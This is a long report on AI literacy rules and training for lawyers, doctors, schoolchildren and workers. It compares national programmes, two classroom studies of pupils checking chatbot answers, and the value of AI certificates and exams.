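From January 2027, the New Jersey Supreme Court's *Notice and Order* (2026) requires lawyers to spend at least one of their 24 hours of continuing education every two years on "technology-related subjects". These include AI, data breaches and electronic evidence, so a lawyer can meet the requirement without studying AI. Lawyers certify their own compliance and keep the records. The first reports are due in early 2028.

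Doctors are in a similar position to lawyers, but AI output is harder for them to check. The Federation of State Medical Boards represents the bodies that license American doctors. Its 2024 guidance on AI in clinical practice states that doctors who choose to use AI accept responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations, and should be ready to explain why they followed or rejected one. The guidance itself isn't binding, but boards can already discipline doctors for substandard care. A lawyer can look up a cited case in a minute or two, while a radiologist who doubts an AI's reading of a scan may have only another opinion to compare it with. Advice to check the output is therefore much less helpful to the radiologist, who would need to know how often the system is wrong, and on which patients.

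### National programmes

In February 2026, the US Department of Labor published an AI literacy framework for the agencies and training providers that run workforce programmes. It covers five areas: how AI works, what it can be used for, how to direct it, how to evaluate its output and how to use it responsibly. The framework is guidance, and providers don't have to follow it. It may matter most as a common outline, because it includes evaluating output, which a course designed to sell a product could easily leave out.

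In June 2025 the British government and a group of technology companies pledged to train 7.5 million workers in AI by 2030. In January 2026 they raised the target to 10 million, nearly a third of the workforce. By then the programme had delivered about a million courses, but the number of people trained may be lower, because someone who takes three short courses counts three times. This kind of target also favours short courses, because a twenty-minute course adds as much to the total as a twenty-hour one.

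Singapore's SkillsFuture scheme pays a large part of the fee for approved courses, including courses on AI. In 2024 it gave citizens aged 40 and over an extra S$4,000 in training credit. The 2026 budget added six months' free access to premium AI tools for people who take selected AI courses. Free access should get more people to practise. It also encourages them to use AI more, and that will make them safer only if the courses teach them well how to check its output. SkillsFuture's total spending and enrolment figures don't show how many people studied AI, because they include many other subjects.

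Finland's *Elements of AI* course started in 2018 with the aim of teaching the basics to 1% of Finns, or about 55,000 people. More than a million people worldwide have since signed up, but only a minority have finished. To earn a certificate, learners must do exercises and get at least half of them right. The certificate is therefore some evidence of learning, unlike one that only records attendance, though people do the exercises at home and can look up the answers.

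Enrolment and completion figures don't measure whether people check AI output more carefully after training, and the evidence gap that Velasco and colleagues found also exists for public programmes like these.

### Comparison with the EU

| Model | Who is covered | What training or knowledge | Proof | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 4 | Staff and others using AI for providers and deployers | Measures suited to people, context and those affected | No set form; an internal record is enough | Varies by country |
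| Texas | Public employees and officials, mostly by computer use | One state-certified course a year | Completion reports and, for local governments, audits | Repayment of certain grants and a two-year ban |
| US AI Training Act | Civilian federal staff in procurement, engineering and related work | An annual programme with topics set by law | Participation figures | None |
| US lawyers' competence duty | Lawyers | Reasonable understanding of the tool they use | None in advance | Professional discipline |
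| New Jersey education rule | Lawyers licensed in the state | One hour on technology every two years | Self-certification | Enforced through licensing rules |
| UK, Singapore, Finland | Anyone eligible who signs up | Depends on the course | Badge or certificate, where offered | None |

The EU has the widest binding duty in the table and one of the vaguest. Texas is far more specific, but it specifies attendance, which an auditor can count. Only the lawyers' duty is directly about being able to use a particular tool properly, and it works partly because lawyers have a licence to lose, which most office workers don't. If the electricity company moved its clerk to a private utility in Dallas, none of the American rules here would require any AI training, though the clerk would have to take a certified course every year if the city owned the utility.

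## What do schools teach about AI, and does it change how pupils use it?

Schools can reach people no employer will ever train, including many future loan applicants and electricity customers whose cases AI will help decide. Several governments now require or recommend lessons about AI, but few researchers have checked whether the lessons change what pupils do. Two controlled studies of this had different results. French pupils questioned a chatbot more after a two-hour workshop. Estonian pupils who read a short text rejected more of ChatGPT's correct answers without catching significantly more of its wrong ones.

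### Learning about AI and learning with AI

Learning about AI means studying how it works, where it fails and how it affects people. Pupils learn with AI when they use it to study something else, for example by having a chatbot coach them through an algebra problem. They can do either without the other. A class can discuss a printed copy of a wrong AI answer without using AI, and a pupil can use an AI tutor for years without learning why it makes mistakes.

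Most of the evidence is about learning with AI. Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) found only 52 studies that could test the causal effects of generative AI in education, up from 20 in March (covered for Education Week by Schwartz, 2026, in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*). Summaries of this research can also mislead. Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, reports on an audit that found serious flaws in studies pooling earlier results. All of the studies it examined had favoured AI.

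Even a perfect trial of an AI maths tutor would show only whether pupils learned more maths, not whether they would notice when the tutor was wrong. So a government that gives every pupil a chatbot can't cite good exam results as evidence of AI literacy.

### The European and UNESCO frameworks

On 18 June 2026 the European Commission and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, presented an AI literacy framework for primary and secondary schools. The Commission's *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners* calls it a common reference, and no school has to follow it. CodeAI, formerly Code.org, supported the work. It is an American non-profit that large technology companies have long helped to fund.

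The AILit Framework has 19 competences in four domains:

- *Engage with AI* (seven competences) covers recognising AI, checking its output, and understanding its biases and its use of energy.
- *Create with AI* (four) covers using AI to develop ideas, and questions of copyright.
- *Manage AI* (four) covers deciding whether to use AI at all and which steps of a task to give it.
- *Shape AI* (four) covers how people design, evaluate and improve AI systems.

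Each competence has basic, intermediate and advanced levels, each with a classroom task. The 2025 draft had 22 competences and a domain called "designing AI", according to Malta's digital innovation authority, MDIA.

The third competence under *Engage with AI*, judging whether to accept, revise or reject an output, is the closest to safety. In the intermediate task, pupils plan a day in their home town for a tourist. The teacher hands out restaurant recommendations from an AI system, and small groups check them against other sources for places that have closed, wrong details and restaurants that never existed. The pupils then decide which restaurants a visitor would like.

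The task trains pupils to catch errors of commission, such as recommending a restaurant that doesn't exist. Because the pupils know the town, they may also notice that the list leaves out the best restaurant. They would find it much harder to notice such an omission for a town they had never visited. The clerk who sees only a summary of a customer's letter is in roughly the same position.

Schools are not supposed to add a new subject for AI literacy. *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (Rowe, 2026) explains that people consulted on the draft framework wanted material that teachers could use in existing lessons, and that some activities need no AI tools. This makes the framework easy to adopt, but it also means that a school can say it follows the framework without changing its timetable, and parents would have trouble finding out how much their children had been taught. An outside check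 may come in 2029, when the OECD's PISA study will assess media and AI literacy for the first time (KI-Campus, *AI Literacy Framework published by OECD and the European Commission*, 2026).

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, published its *AI competency framework for students* in 2024. It has twelve competencies in four groups: a human-centred mindset, the ethics of AI, AI techniques and applications, and AI system design. Pupils progress from understanding to applying to creating. *AILit Framework* (Romano, 2026) lists UNESCO's work among the sources of the European framework.

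Half of the groups in UNESCO's framework are about the technology and how to build it. The framework also explicitly covers human accountability and citizenship, which could help future voters judge how public bodies use AI. The European framework is better for teaching pupils to catch errors, because a teacher can use the restaurant task right away. UNESCO's is more useful to a ministry planning a full course that ends with pupils building something.

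### Four school systems

Since autumn 2025, Beijing's primary and secondary schools have had to provide at least eight class hours of AI education a year, either as a separate course or within subjects such as science. If lessons last about 45 minutes, a pupil who got the minimum every year from age 6 to 18 would have about seventy hours in total. China's national guidance from 2025 bars primary pupils from using open-ended content generators on their own.

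Under its AI Leap programme, launched in September 2025, Estonia planned to give 20,000 pupils aged about 16 and 17 access to AI tools in the first year and to train 3,000 teachers. The programme focuses on access and teacher training and has no equivalent of Beijing's eight lessons. The state and private donors share the cost, and OpenAI supplies a version of ChatGPT made for education.

Since 2019, India's Central Board of Secondary Education, a national school board, has offered AI as an optional subject from about age 14. It later added a 15-hour module for younger pupils. Intel and IBM helped develop teaching materials. In October 2025 the education ministry announced that AI and computational thinking would start in class 3, at about age 8, from the 2026–27 school year. The ministry planned handbooks and training for teachers through an existing national scheme.

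California's law is much weaker than Beijing's rule. A 2024 act requires the state's curriculum commission to consider including AI literacy when it next revises its frameworks for mathematics, science and history, but sets no minimum hours. California revises each framework roughly every eight years, so some pupils could finish school before the change reaches their lessons.

AI companies have a commercial interest in these programmes, because a pupil who learns on one company's chatbot may keep using it as an adult. A company that supplies both the tool and the lesson has more reason to teach pupils how to use AI than when not to use it. The European framework treats choosing not to use AI as a separate competence, so a ministry can check whether a supplier's course covers it. But companies also have expertise and money that many ministries lack, and a sponsored course may be better than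 none.

New York City has dealt with part of this problem by barring its schools and their staff from accepting gifts from vendors, including free software that would normally cost money.

### Restrictions in New York and Los Angeles

On 2 September 2026 New York and Los Angeles, the two largest school districts in the United States, both restricted pupils' use of generative AI for a year. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*, notes that Los Angeles had also banned ChatGPT in December 2022 and New York had blocked it a month later, but both were moving towards allowing it by the following summer.

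New York City bars pupils from using software with generative AI through grade 8, or about age 14. The ban affects nearly 600,000 children, two-thirds of the total, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). In high schools, up to 50,000 pupils can take part in five pilots, each with one approved tool. One pilot uses Intel's AI-Ready Schools, in which pupils develop AI solutions to local problems. Another uses Playlab, where activities include checking AI output for bias and faulty reasoning. The policy has exceptions for assistive technology and career programmes.

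All New York high school pupils must also complete two 45-minute modules on how AI works, data privacy, bias and appropriate use, according to New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*. The city has therefore restricted pupils' use of AI for learning while requiring them to learn something about how it works and how to use it. The modules total ninety minutes a year, which is a quarter of Beijing's minimum and less than the length of the French workshop. The published outline doesn't mention practice in checking AI output.

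*LAUSD students barred from AI use* (Dale, 2026) reports that Los Angeles went further, blocking generative AI on district devices for all of its estimated 378,000 pupils, a decision that surprised even school board members. Previously, pupils aged 13 or over could use approved tools once they had completed lessons in digital citizenship and reviewed the district's rules, according to K-12 Dive.

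That earlier rule required pupils to take the lesson before they could use the tool, much as New York State requires training at agencies that choose its AI assistant. The district said it made the change to review how schools use AI and what safeguards they need. It has not published evidence on whether the lessons worked.

Neither city can do much about AI at home. A Los Angeles pupil can do homework with a chatbot on a personal phone, although the block still applies if the pupil signs in to a district profile. *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026) points out that a ban is hard to carry out even on school equipment, now that companies are adding AI to so many ordinary tools. The restrictions will therefore reduce supervised use more reliably than total use, and pupils who use AI unsupervised have nobody to point out a mistake.

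Supporters of a pause have a serious argument too. Children who let a chatbot do their reasoning may never learn to reason well, and a pause gives districts time to find out which uses help. LAist's *Should LAUSD restrict generative AI?* (2026) reports mixed reactions among both experts and pupils in Los Angeles. The idea is still spreading, and candidates for Chicago's school board have been signing a pledge for a three-year moratorium, according to Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026).

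Schools can still teach about AI where its use is banned. In the restaurant task the teacher supplies the output, so a school in either city could probably run it. But pupils need access to a chatbot to practise questioning one, and the best evidence that lessons work comes from pupils who had that practice.

### A workshop that changed behaviour

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani et al., 2026) studied 116 pupils aged 13 to 15 at one French school. Seventy-six attended a two-hour workshop and 40 did not. The school timetable determined which classes took part, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as ability in science.

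The workshop began with how language models produce text and why a fluent answer can be wrong or incomplete. The class then discussed common faults in AI answers. Next, small groups received a goal and a draft prompt, predicted whether the prompt would work, tried it, judged the answer, and revised the prompt or asked a follow-up question. The practice tasks and the later test covered different subject matter, but pupils judged and revised prompts in much the same way in both.

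Two days later, every pupil had 90 minutes to solve six science problems with a chatbot, usually GPT-4o mini. Each problem came with a suggested prompt that the pupil could use or replace. Three prompts were complete. The other three left out information from the problem, so they tended to produce generic or incomplete answers. The researchers didn't tell the pupils about this difference.

| Result | Workshop | No workshop |
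|---|---|---|
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a complete prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average final mark out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The clearest change was that pupils from the workshop asked follow-up questions roughly twice as often. They also judged more accurately whether the chatbot's answers were correct. Their marks were only about one point higher, and both groups did poorly considering they had an AI system to help them.

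Trained and untrained pupils differed so little in how often they rejected complete prompts that the gap could be chance, which suggests the workshop did not simply make pupils more suspicious. When untrained pupils replaced a complete prompt, their answers were about four points worse than when they accepted one, but trained pupils showed no such drop. However, the workshop did not significantly improve pupils' overall ability to tell complete prompts from incomplete ones. Clerc and colleagues think it may have helped pupils act on doubts they already had.

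These results are weaker evidence about how pupils handle false answers than the title suggests. The bad answers came from vague prompts, so pupils mostly had to notice when an answer didn't address their problem. Nobody had planted wrong facts in the answers, and the workshop didn't teach pupils to check facts against outside sources. Even if the electricity clerk writes a good prompt, the summary may give 4,700 for a meter reading of 4,100.

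The evidence is also weaker than the percentages suggest. Whole classes took the workshop together, but the main analyses treated pupils as independent of their classes, so one unusually good class could account for part of the effect. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. If they were less conscientious than the rest, their absence would make the trained group's results look better than they should.

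Before the test, pupils also filled in questionnaires about their views of AI and their thinking habits. Their answers did not predict how they handled the chatbot and had almost no correlation with their marks (0.01 for the AI questionnaire and 0.04 for the one on thinking habits). An earlier study with similar tasks found some links between what pupils reported and what they did, so questionnaires may sometimes be useful. But a school that had evaluated this workshop only by questionnaire would have seen very little change and might have dropped it.

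### A text that made pupils too cautious

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) describes a smaller but properly randomised experiment with 36 Estonian pupils aged 18 and 19. About half spent around four minutes reading a text that explained how ChatGPT works, showed examples of its mistakes and gave tips on using it. The others read only a general introduction.

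Each pupil then saw eight logic puzzles with ChatGPT's solution to each. Four solutions were right, and four were wrong answers that ChatGPT had actually given. The pupils had to decide whether to use each solution.

Pupils who had read the full text accepted 49% of the wrong solutions, compared with 56% in the other group. That difference could easily be due to chance. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the plausible effect between 27 percentage points fewer wrong solutions accepted and 13 points more, so the experiment can't rule out a useful benefit. The harm was clearer, as the full text raised the share of correct solutions that pupils rejected from 19% to 37%.

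Appropriate reliance requires both rates to be good. Across both, the pupils who read the full text made the right choice about 57% of the time, and the others about 62%. The text appears to have made pupils warier but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They still felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely.

Rejecting a wrong answer also often failed to lead pupils to the right one. Across both groups, pupils rejected wrong solutions 69 times but then chose the right answer themselves only 22 times. Guessing among the four options would have produced about 17 right answers. Many of these pupils suspected ChatGPT was wrong but lacked the logic skills to solve the puzzle themselves.

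The experiment exaggerates how much caution harms pupils' performance. After pupils rejected ChatGPT's answer, the options they saw never included it, so anyone who rejected a correct answer was certain to get the puzzle wrong. In an ordinary lesson, a cautious pupil could work through the problem and come back to the chatbot's answer.

Puppart and Aru had reason to expect better results, because a five-minute text had improved reliance in an earlier experiment with university students. The French workshop lasted much longer and included practice, which is the most obvious explanation for its better results. But the pupils were also younger, and the researchers tested something closer to what they had taught. A trial comparing a text and a workshop on the same task would be needed to show how much the practice mattered.

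Neither experiment measured cheating. The researchers told pupils to use the chatbot, so using it broke no rule. A pupil who learns to write better prompts could also use that skill to cheat more successfully. The effects may be short-lived, too. The Estonian pupils took the test straight after reading, and the French pupils took it two days after the workshop. Neither team tested whether the effects lasted through a summer holiday.

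### What a curriculum can do for governance

Unlike every other instrument, compulsory lessons reach people who would never sign up for a course. AI will make decisions about some of them. A loan applicant who learned at school that an AI score can rest on very little data may know to ask for a person to look at the file.

Teaching pupils about AI takes years to benefit workplaces. A 14-year-old who takes a course in 2026 and goes on to university will probably start full-time work around 2034. A government worried about how bank staff will use AI next year can't solve that problem in schools, and shouldn't treat a new curriculum as a reason to require less of banks.

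Course content can also go out of date before pupils leave school. The European framework is six months old, but one of its knowledge statements is that AI lacks critical thinking and originality, and the works it cites for this were published between 2016 and 2023. That is a poor thing to teach as settled fact about the systems of late 2026. The experiments are dated too. The Estonian puzzles were written for 13- and 14-year-olds, and today's best models would have little trouble with them. The French pupils' skill with incomplete prompts would be less useful with a chatbot that asks for missing information.

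Pupils still have to check the output of better models, but when mistakes are rare and sophisticated, they can't rely on a list of typical AI errors and have to know the subject or know where to look. The Estonian pupils who rejected a wrong solution and then picked another wrong one lacked that knowledge. If heavy use of AI in the early years leaves children weaker at mathematics or reading, it will also leave them less able to catch the AI's mistakes later. This is the part of New York's case for restrictions that bears most directly on safety.

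The most durable things a school can teach about AI are probably the least technical: comparing a claim with an independent source, asking what an answer has left out, and deciding that some tasks aren't worth giving to AI. These can fit into history or science lessons and don't depend on any company's product. Lessons on particular tools go out of date much faster, and employers will have to provide most of that training, once the pupils have jobs and the tools they will use exist.

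## What do workplace courses teach, and what does a certificate prove?

Workplace courses mostly teach how AI works and how to use it. Some also cover its typical mistakes, but few mention practice in finding them. The credentials on sale range from a €9.90 certificate for a short course to a $799 professional exam, and even the expensive ones don't test whether someone like the electricity clerk would notice a wrong summary.

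### What the courses contain

The European Commission's *Living repository to foster learning and exchange on AI literacy* (2025) appeared two days after Article 4 began to apply. By April 2025 it had 28 entries, collected in the EU AI Office's *Living Repository of AI Literacy Practices* (2025). Nineteen came from organisations with at least 250 employees, and about half from the information and communications industry, so the collection mostly shows the practices of large companies that already know a lot about AI. Gültekin-Várkonyi (2025), in *AI Literacy for Legal AI Systems*, found no entry on AI for courts or lawyers, although some uses of AI by courts count as high-risk.

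The European Commission's *Revamped repository of AI literacy practices* (2025) announced a new version of the repository with more than forty entries. According to the European Digital Innovation Hubs Network's *Updated Repository of AI Literacy Practices* (2025), the new version came out on 19 November 2025, the same day the Commission proposed to drop the AI literacy duty that the entries illustrate.

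Companies described their own training in a survey that covered whom they train, how they adapt the content and how they monitor its impact, but not how many hours they spend on each topic. Two programmes from outside the repository don't give hours per topic either. The U.S. Department of Labor's *The Department of Labor's Artificial Intelligence Literacy Framework* sets no hours, and OpenAI gives only a total for its introductory course, *AI Foundations*. The programmes can therefore be compared only by the topics they cover.

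| Programme | Length | Using tools | Legal rules | Known failures | Checking output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking.com, for legal and public affairs staff | Not stated | Hands-on training planned | One of three parts | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Generali, for all staff | Not stated | Courses on its own AI systems | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Asimov AI, for customers | One or more calls | Its own platform | Not mentioned | False statements in legislative work | Not mentioned |
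| US Labor Department framework | Not set | Two of five areas | Part of one area | Part of one area | One of five areas |
| OpenAI, *AI Foundations* | 60–75 minutes | Prompting and context | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | A learning goal |

The courses may cover more than their descriptions mention. But Booking.com, Generali and Asimov AI wrote their descriptions for a public collection of examples, and a company whose course included an exercise in finding errors would have had good reason to mention it. None of the five descriptions uses the term "automation bias". The Labor Department comes closest, telling workers to verify results and "avoid overreliance".

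Asimov AI, an Italian firm with at most 15 employees, gives the most specific lesson on failures. It sells software for legislative work and, on calls with the teams that will use it, explains why the software produces false statements about legislation, what damage they can do and how far they can be prevented. This is probably more useful to someone checking the software's output than an hour on AI in general. However, the firm decides how frank to be about its own product.

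Booking.com's course starts with basic terms, moves on to the company's own AI and ends with regulation. One of its main examples is the history of the company's models for combating payment fraud. This example is a sensible way to interest lawyers who deal with fraud, but it won't help them much when a chatbot leaves a clause out of a contract summary.

Generali, an Italian insurer, offers basic courses to everyone, intermediate ones to people who use AI systems and advanced ones to people who build them. Employees have to take an assessment before the higher levels. This fits Article 4's instruction to consider what people already know. Generali also says that the programme fosters "familiarity with and trust in AI systems" and that this speeds up adoption. Trust is useful when a system is reliable, but a course that raised trust in every system could make automation bias worse.

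The Labor Department's framework gives the most prominence to checking AI output. Workers should compare output with trusted sources, look for missing steps and faulty logic, and judge whether the answer covers the whole task. In one suggested exercise, they compare AI's work with a person's, which might reveal an omission like the missing dialysis machine. A 75-minute course that divided its time equally among the framework's five areas would spend 15 minutes on checking. The framework also concentrates on generative AI, so a course that followed it closely might not prepare a loan officer to question a credit score.

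Companies mostly judge their courses by attendance and satisfaction. Booking.com counts how many people watch or listen to the training. Asimov AI's chief executive phones customers to ask whether they understand AI better. Generali tracks gains in specific skills, but its published results are about careers and business. For example, roughly 40% of participants had a change of role afterwards. The German energy company EnBW reports a marked improvement on standardised tests but doesn't give the scores.

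EnBW also has algorithms that check whether meter readings are plausible. Such a check might stop our clerk from billing for 4,700 instead of 4,100 even if the clerk had no training, but it would not help the customer on dialysis.

### From a €9.90 certificate to an audited company

At the low end, Provimedia's *AI Literacy under Article 4 of the EU AI Act* (2026) advertises a course that takes roughly 90 minutes and costs from €9.90 per employee, including a dated certificate with a QR code for verification. The electricity company could train its forty clerks for as little as €396, plus about 60 hours of working time, which would cost far more. EU law doesn't require a certificate, so the company would mainly be buying a record of who took the course and when.

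OpenAI's badges are free and involve a quiz of 10 to 20 questions drawn from a bank of 50. Learners need 80% to pass, and anyone who fails can try again with a new random selection. Someone who knows the answers to 35 of the 50 questions has about a 36% chance of passing a ten-question quiz at the first attempt, and about a 74% chance of passing within three attempts, even if they learn nothing in between. OpenAI doesn't mention any supervision, and a current chatbot could presumably answer most of the questions.

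OpenAI says these badges "are not certifications", but its terms are easy to confuse. When OpenAI (2025) launched *AI Foundations* inside ChatGPT, it said that completing the course would earn people a certification verifying "job-ready AI skills". A full OpenAI Certification would require more courses and a practical project. The large American testing organisation ETS and two other partners were to help with the quality of the courses and tests. OpenAI wants to certify 10 million Americans by 2030.

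OpenAI's certification programme is still much less accessible than its badges, because the programme's app is open only to invited business and education customers. Some of the programme's assessments involve role-play, which can be closer to real work than multiple-choice questions. An employer reading a CV should therefore check which OpenAI credential the applicant has.

Other technology companies run supervised exams for a fee. *AI Certification 2026* (Aleinikov, 2026) covers those of Amazon Web Services, Google, NVIDIA, Anthropic and Salesforce.

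The best-known exam-based credential in AI governance is probably the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP) from the IAPP, an association that began in the privacy profession. IAPP's *AIGP Exam* lists the price as $649 for members and $799 for others. Candidates answer 100 questions in two and three-quarter hours, at a test centre or under remote supervision. According to the IAPP's *AIGP Candidate Handbook 2023* (2024), 85 of the questions count towards the score and about 30% relate to case studies. Candidates need no particular experience or prior qualification.

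The IAPP doesn't publish a pass rate for its AIGP exam, according to *AIGP Pass Rate*, an exam-preparation page on aigptest.web.app. The site's estimate that about half of candidates pass on their first attempt relies on loosely described "community data".

AIGP holders must renew their certification every two years by earning 20 continuing education credits and paying a fee, which IAPP membership covers. They don't have to retake the exam. Under the 2024 rules, they could earn the credits with twelve hours of podcasts, 200 pages of reading and a three-hour event. They report non-IAPP activities themselves, subject to random audits. Renewal therefore shows that someone has continued to follow the subject, but not that they could still pass the exam.

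**ISO/IEC 42001** is a standard for how an organisation manages AI, and the certificate goes to the organisation. Auditors examine the policies, responsibilities and records it uses to control its AI systems. Like ISO's other management standards, it requires the organisation to work out what competence its people need and keep evidence that they have it. The price depends largely on the organisation's size. Certificates normally last three years, with an audit each year.

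Accreditation bodies check the auditors in turn. Inside Public Accounting's *Aprio Earns Accreditation for AI Governance Certification* (2026) reports that ANAB, the main American accreditation body, approved the American accounting firm Aprio in April to certify organisations under ISO/IEC 42001. IAS (2026), another accreditation body, applies a separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, to firms that issue these certifications.

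An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can show a customer that the electricity company has a process for training its clerks, but not how well any particular clerk performs. It also doesn't automatically show compliance with the AI Act. Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* that the Act allows providers to rely on European harmonised standards or on specifications from the Commission. ISO/IEC 42001 comes from the international standards bodies, although the European committee can adopt their work.

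Individuals can also earn certifications in ISO/IEC 42001, which adds to the confusion. TRECCERT sells one for people who set up an AI management system and another for people who audit one.

| Credential | Holder | Price | What it takes | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provimedia certificate | Individual | From €9.90 | A course of roughly 90 minutes | None advertised |
| OpenAI *AI Foundations* badge | Individual | Free | A 60–75 minute course and a quiz with retries | None stated |
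| AIGP | Individual | $649–799 | A supervised exam of 2¾ hours | Every two years, by credits and a fee |
| TRECCERT ISO/IEC 42001 certifications | Individual | €519 introductory, €699 standard | A remotely supervised exam | Required |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Organisation | Varies | An audit | Usually every three years, with yearly audits |

### How to build a sound certification

ISO/IEC 17024 is the international standard for bodies that certify people. European Accreditation's *Publication of the new international standards* dates the current edition to 1 April 2026. Certifiers have 36 months to switch to it, according to IAS, so some credentials will still follow the 2012 edition during that time.

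*ISO/IEC 17024 Conformity Assessment*, from Ireland's accreditation body, INAB, describes how a certifier starts with a job analysis, identifying the tasks that make up the job and the competence needed for each. The certifier then works out any entry requirements, confirms that the exam matches the job and decides how often people must renew. INAB defines competence as the ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results, so knowing that AI summaries contain errors would not be enough.

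For the electricity clerk, one task would be to compare the meter reading in the summary with the one in the letter. Another would be to recognise which letters are too important to handle from a summary alone. The exam could give candidates twenty letters with summaries, some of which contain errors planted by the examiner. A multiple-choice question about what "hallucination" means wouldn't test either skill.

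A pass mark such as 80% means little by itself, because the questions may be easy or hard. A common way to set one is to have experts estimate how a barely competent person would do on each question. The IAPP's pass mark comes from an exam board and statistical analysis. The IAPP converts results to a scale from 100 to 500, where 300 is a pass, so a score of 300 doesn't mean the candidate got 60% of the questions right.

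The examiner should also be independent of the trainer. A company that sells a course and grades its own customers has a reason to let them pass, and a teacher who knows the questions may teach only those. According to ANSI's listing, the 2012 edition has separate clauses on impartiality and on a certifier's relation to training. The IAPP sells both the training and the exam but had different groups of experts write them. OpenAI supplies the course, the quiz and the product the course teaches people to use.

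The new edition also has rules for certifiers that use AI in their work, according to iTeh Standards' *Conformity assessment*. These rules could matter for assessments like OpenAI's role-plays, where candidates may receive AI-generated feedback along with a score.

A certifier can say that it follows ISO/IEC 17024, but accreditation means that an outside body has checked. TRECCERT has ANAB accreditation for its two ISO/IEC 42001 certifications and says they were the first of their kind to get it from a national accreditation body. IAPP's *ANAB Accreditation* names four accredited credentials, all in privacy, and the AIGP is not among them. The lack of accreditation doesn't make the AIGP a bad exam, and the IAPP follows several of the same practices. But accreditation for one credential doesn't necessarily extend to everything an organisation sells. PECB's *Accreditations and Affiliations*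 lists ISO/IEC 17024 accreditations from several countries, and a buyer of a PECB AI certification would need to check whether any of them covers it.

Accreditation also doesn't make a credential relevant. A TRECCERT-certified auditor may be excellent at examining a company's AI policies but no better than anyone else at spotting a wrong meter reading.

### What a pass reveals

Suppose, using invented figures, that a company has 1,000 employees and 300 of them can reliably catch errors in AI output. Everyone takes a short course and then an easy quiz. Of the 300 competent employees, 95% pass. So do 85% of the other 700, because the questions are mostly about definitions.

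The company now has 880 certificate holders, of whom 285, or about 32%, are competent. Among employees picked at random, 30% would be competent, so holding a certificate is almost no evidence of competence.

Suppose the company instead uses a harder test in which people have to find errors planted on purpose, and 80% of the competent employees pass but only 20% of the others do.

| | Easy quiz | Test with seeded errors |
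|---|---|---|
| Competent employees who pass | 285 of 300 | 240 of 300 |
| Other employees who pass | 595 of 700 | 140 of 700 |
| Share of holders who are competent | 32% | 63% |

How much a pass raises the odds that an employee is competent depends on the ratio between the two pass rates. Before any test, there are three competent employees for every seven others. Competent employees are four times as likely as the others to pass the harder test, so among those who pass there are twelve competent employees for every seven others, which means 63% are competent. On the quiz, competent employees are only about 1.1 times as likely to pass (95% versus 85%), so the odds barely change.

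Making the quiz harder wouldn't necessarily improve it. Most people would fail a quiz on obscure dates in AI history, but those who passed might be no better at catching errors than those who failed. For the same reason, an exam's overall pass rate doesn't measure its quality. If half of AIGP candidates fail, the exam may be demanding or the candidates may be badly prepared.

Retakes weaken even a good test. If everyone can take the harder test up to three times, and each attempt is independent, nearly all the competent employees will eventually pass, but so will almost half of the others. The share of certificate holders who are competent then falls from 63% to about 47%. Real attempts aren't fully independent, and some people will learn from failing, so the fall might be smaller. Still, a certifier that allows unlimited retakes should at least change the questions and make people wait between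 attempts.

But the harder test fails 60 people who can do the job, and the company would lose good reviewers if it took them off AI work. Only 63% of those who pass can reliably catch errors. A bank choosing someone to oversee credit scoring would want more evidence, such as a second test or a check of the person's actual decisions.

The course may still have raised the number of competent employees from 200 to 300, but the company can't tell from an easy quiz whether it did.

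### Who relies on these credentials?

Salivio (2026), in *Pearson Credly passes 150 million digital credentials*, reports that AI-related credentials on Credly, a platform for digital badges, grew by 125% in a year, with more than six million issued. A recruiter can look up who issued a badge and what the holder had to do for it. This makes qualifications harder to invent and lets the recruiter see whether a badge required a quiz or an exam.

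There is less evidence that employers give AI badges much weight. Salivio cites a survey in which 70% of employers said they used skills-based hiring, up from 65% a year earlier, but employers can judge skills through an interview or a trial task without a badge. Human Resources Director's *Employers demand certifications but few young workers are pursuing them* (2026) reports that nine in ten organisations require certified skills, but these need not be AI skills.

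The wider credential market gives reason for caution. *Companies invent credentials without proof they pay off* (Butrymowicz, 2026) cites a count of more than 1.8 million different credentials in the United States, including school diplomas and degrees. Will Markow, who runs a firm that studies the technology workforce, told Butrymowicz that only a small number of them are in significant demand.

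Butrymowicz investigated IronCircle, a company that ran cybersecurity courses under the names of universities. It had promised students a voucher for the established CompTIA Security+ exam, but later recommended a new credential of its own, which an adviser said was aligned with CompTIA's. CompTIA's spokesman had never heard of the new credential and doubted that the course would be enough to pass the CompTIA exam. IronCircle closed in June 2026. A company could in principle do the same with AI courses.

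Regulators mostly don't rely on these credentials. The EU doesn't ask for them, and Texas certifies courses rather than people. The AIGP isn't on the US Defense Department's list of certifications that can qualify people for cyber jobs, according to Training Camp's *What is AIGP*. Governments could rely more on personal certification in future, since authorities can use ISO/IEC 17024 to designate certifiers (ISO, 2026).

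Before relying on a credential, a regulator should find out whether people who hold it do better at work. A job analysis can show that an exam covers the right tasks, but not that those who pass will perform them well under pressure. OpenAI, the IAPP and TRECCERT describe their assessments without giving figures on holders' later performance. OpenAI does cite research that workers with AI skills earn about 50% more, but higher pay may reflect their occupation or education, and it doesn't measure how many errors they catch.

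A proper validation study would record people's exam results, give them ordinary work containing planted errors some months later, and compare how many errors the high and low scorers caught. It would have to include people who failed, because a study of certificate holders alone couldn't show whether the exam separates good reviewers from bad ones. It would also have to count how often people rejected correct output. OpenAI could probably organise this more easily than most, because its first pilot partners included Walmart and Accenture, which have enough employees for a large comparison.

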